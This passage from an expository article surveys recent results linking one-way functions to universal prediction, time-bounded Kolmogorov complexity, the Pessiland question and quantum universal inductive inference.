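which is roughly how much longer its description becomes when we insist on fast programs. A random string of 1,000 bits has almost no depth, since it has no short description of either kind. Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithm takes time exponential in the depth of the source's secret information, so a random 1,000-bit secret is no obstacle. An efficient process produces a string whose depth exceeds log t by j bits with probability at most about 2^(−j). The algorithm therefore predicts most sources that an efficient process could have set up, but not all sources.

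Deep strings occur in questions about long computations. One example is a list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers that a short program can compute, but only by running for an immense time. If there is no faster way to describe the list, its depth is close to 1,000. This algorithm's guarantee would not cover a source with such a list built into it, even if one-way functions did not exist.

In one application, an eavesdropper listens to two parties who share a secret and tries to imitate the next message. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum had shown in 2006 that this is possible if one-way functions don't exist and the eavesdropper knows the parties' programs. The new algorithm doesn't need the programs and needs fewer messages. For a secret of s bits, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of messages falls from about s/(ε⁴δ²) to s/(ε²δ). With s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, it falls from about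 100 million to 100,000.

Imitating a source can be less accurate than always guessing the most likely label. If a label is 1 with probability 2/3, an extrapolator that draws labels with the same probability is right only 5/9 of the time, while always guessing 1 is right 2/3 of the time. Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this loss of accuracy by drawing many samples from the extrapolator and guessing the majority label. They prove that several learning tasks of this kind are efficiently solvable on average exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

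### How hard is it to recognise a compressible string?

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike K, it is computable by trying all programs for t steps each, but this takes exponential time. Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist exactly when Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough. The result holds for every polynomial time limit t that is at least slightly larger than n.

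Mild hardness is a weak requirement, because a trivial method is already nearly right. Fewer than one in a million 1,000-bit strings have a program more than 20 bits shorter than themselves, so answering "1,000" for every string is almost always close. An algorithm that did only slightly better could break every one-way function.

To show that a one-way function makes Kᵗ hard to compute, Liu and Pass start from an older argument. A pseudorandom generator's output has low complexity, because the seed and the generator's program describe it, while random strings almost always have high complexity. Anyone who could compute Kᵗ for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. The argument fails for an algorithm that sometimes errs. With a 256-bit seed and 1,000 bits of output, the generator's outputs make up at most a fraction 2⁻⁷⁴⁴ of all 1,000-bit strings,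 so an algorithm that rarely errs could still be wrong on all of them.

Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. If g is a permutation, we can output g(x), y and several hidden bits of x. With ten extra bits, one string in 1,024 is a possible output, so an algorithm that errs on one string in 10,000 can be wrong on at most about a tenth of the outputs. In the general proof, the number of extra bits grows like log n, so it eventually exceeds the length of the generator's program and makes the difference in complexity detectable.

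The proof of the other direction uses a function that takes a length l and a program, runs the first l bits of the program for t steps, and returns l together with the output. To find the length of the shortest program that outputs a string z within t steps, we can try to invert this function at (1, z), (2, z), (3, z) and so on until we succeed. The inverter only has to work on typical outputs of the function, but no string of n bits is much rarer among these outputs than among random strings. The inverter therefore fails at most about n times as often on random strings as on the function's outputs. So if Kᵗ is hard on average, this function must be at least weakly one-way, and a standard method turns it into a fully one-way function.

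### Predicting every efficient source

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) extends the result from most sources to all sources of bounded size and running time. A single algorithm predicts the output of any randomised program of at most s bits that runs for at most t steps. The program outputs a sequence of n-bit symbols. At a randomly chosen position, the distribution of the algorithm's predictions must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within ε of the true distribution given the earlier symbols.

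This requires a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. The assumption is that, for every string x and time limit t, a fast randomised algorithm can find a number that is at least K(x) and at most Kᵗ(x) plus a small multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. This would hold if typical NP problems had efficient algorithms that may give up on a few inputs but never answer wrongly. The absence of one-way functions gives us only algorithms for Kᵗ that may be wrong without warning, and nobody knows whether that difference matters.

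The table compares the number of symbols needed for s = 1,000, n = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Running time | Symbols needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor | not computable | s/(ε²δ) | 10⁶ |
| Efficient version | polynomial in t | s × n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 10¹⁴ |
| Version that knows the sequence's length | t^(O(1/δ)) | s/(ε²δ) | 10⁶ |
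| Lower limit for any method | unlimited | s/ε² + s/δ | 1.1 × 10⁵ |

For a fixed δ, the version that knows the length runs in polynomial time and needs only a constant factor more symbols than the theoretical minimum. But the exponent in its running time grows as δ shrinks, and could be ten times as large at δ = 0.01 as at δ = 0.1.

The new algorithm extrapolates Qᵗ by searching through random programs. It divides the past into blocks and supplies all completed blocks as advice, which a program may read but doesn't have to reproduce. The program must match only the current, unfinished block, called the context. Hardly any program would match if it had to reproduce a long sequence in full. If the context has 10 bits, about a thousand random programs are enough to find one that matches, up to a constant factor. When the sequence repeats itself, a very short program can copy the next block from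 the advice.

With this division, a program may need to compute the pattern from the advice, which could be hard. Hirahara and Nanashima use their assumption to prove that it isn't. They show that describing a sequence block by block, each time with the earlier blocks as advice, takes only at most a constant times log t more bits per block than describing it all at once.

A pseudorandom generator would violate this rule. Its seed and program give a short description of the whole sequence, so in a long sequence, describing most blocks would take only about log t bits each, up to a constant factor. If the blocks are much longer than that, a fast search through random short programs would predict them, which is impossible for pseudorandom bits. So the assumption has to rule out one-way functions.

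The rule also limits depth. The total depth of the sequence is about s, so if there are at least s/log t blocks, the average depth of a block given its advice is at most a constant times log t. All but a fraction δ of the blocks therefore have depth at most about (log t)/δ. The running time is exponential in the depth, which gives the t^(O(1/δ)) in the table.

To remove that exponent, the fully polynomial version starts with blocks, about three quarters of which are easy to predict. It merges neighbouring easy blocks, which roughly halves the number of blocks, and repeats. After ten rounds, only about one block in a thousand is left, so nearly all of the original blocks were easy in some round. The algorithm then mixes the predictions from the different rounds. Depth isn't computable, so the algorithm recognises easy blocks by comparing two estimates of their description length.

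Another theorem in the paper gives, without any unproven assumption, a family of polynomial-time algorithms for predicting the next bit. If any efficient algorithm can predict a given source to every fixed accuracy, then some members of the family can too. The family has a separate member for each power that may bound the running time, and no single member covers them all, so the theorem is consistent with the diagonal argument. The theorem also shows that the predictable sources are those whose sequences fast programs can compress block by block, using earlier blocks as advice, to nearly the average length that the source's randomness makes unavoidable. Hirahara and Nanashima expect these algorithms to be too slow to use.

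### Between hard problems and one-way functions

One-way functions can exist only if some NP problems are hard on typical inputs. The converse would fail in Pessiland, a hypothetical world where such problems exist but one-way functions don't. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) reduces the question of whether Pessiland is possible to a small difference between two versions of a learning problem.

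The learner sees random examples with yes-or-no labels. Either some program of s bits predicts nearly all the labels, or no program of up to σ × s bits does noticeably better than guessing, and the learner has to determine which. A larger σ makes the problem easier because the two cases are further apart. The difficulty also depends on l, the amount of advice needed to generate the examples, where the advice may depend on the random bits. Labels from a random function need only one bit of such advice per example, although writing down the whole function would take exponentially many bits.

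Typical NP problems are hard exactly when this learning problem is hard on average for a factor of l^(1−o(1)), where o(1) tends to 0 as l grows. One-way functions exist exactly when this problem is hard on average for a factor of C × l, for some constant C. Pessiland is therefore impossible exactly when hardness at the smaller factor implies hardness at the larger one.

The gap between the two factors is small, but closing it will take new ideas. The smaller factor comes from a proof that a related problem about logical formulas is NP-hard. Hirahara and Nanashima show that this proof can't reach a factor of C × l unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

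### Quantum sources

A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so multiplying primes would no longer be one-way. In *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States*, Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa (2026) ask what universal prediction means when both the source and the learner are quantum. The source prepares a series of quantum systems that may be entangled, meaning they can be correlated in ways that classical systems can't. The learner receives the past systems after they have been measured, along with the measurement results. It must produce a state that matches the next result and the next system, including their correlations with the past.

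Earlier methods for learning from such a series estimate an average over the systems. Hiroka and colleagues object that the average is the same for 010101… and 101010…, although they differ at every position. They prove that if a program of s bits describes the source, a learner with unlimited time can predict the systems in order after about s/(ε²δ) rounds. This bound is the same as Solomonoff's for classical sequences and doesn't depend on the size of the individual systems.

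For efficient quantum learners, the corresponding obstacle is a one-way puzzle. A fast quantum program generates a puzzle together with a valid answer, but no fast quantum algorithm can find a valid answer from the puzzle alone. Checking an answer may be hard too. If such puzzles exist, no efficient learner can solve the general prediction task, even on average. Hiroka and colleagues also prove the converse for learners that see and predict only measurement results. For these learners, efficient prediction on average is possible exactly when one-way puzzles don't exist. They leave open whether the converse holds for learners that must reproduce the quantum systems.
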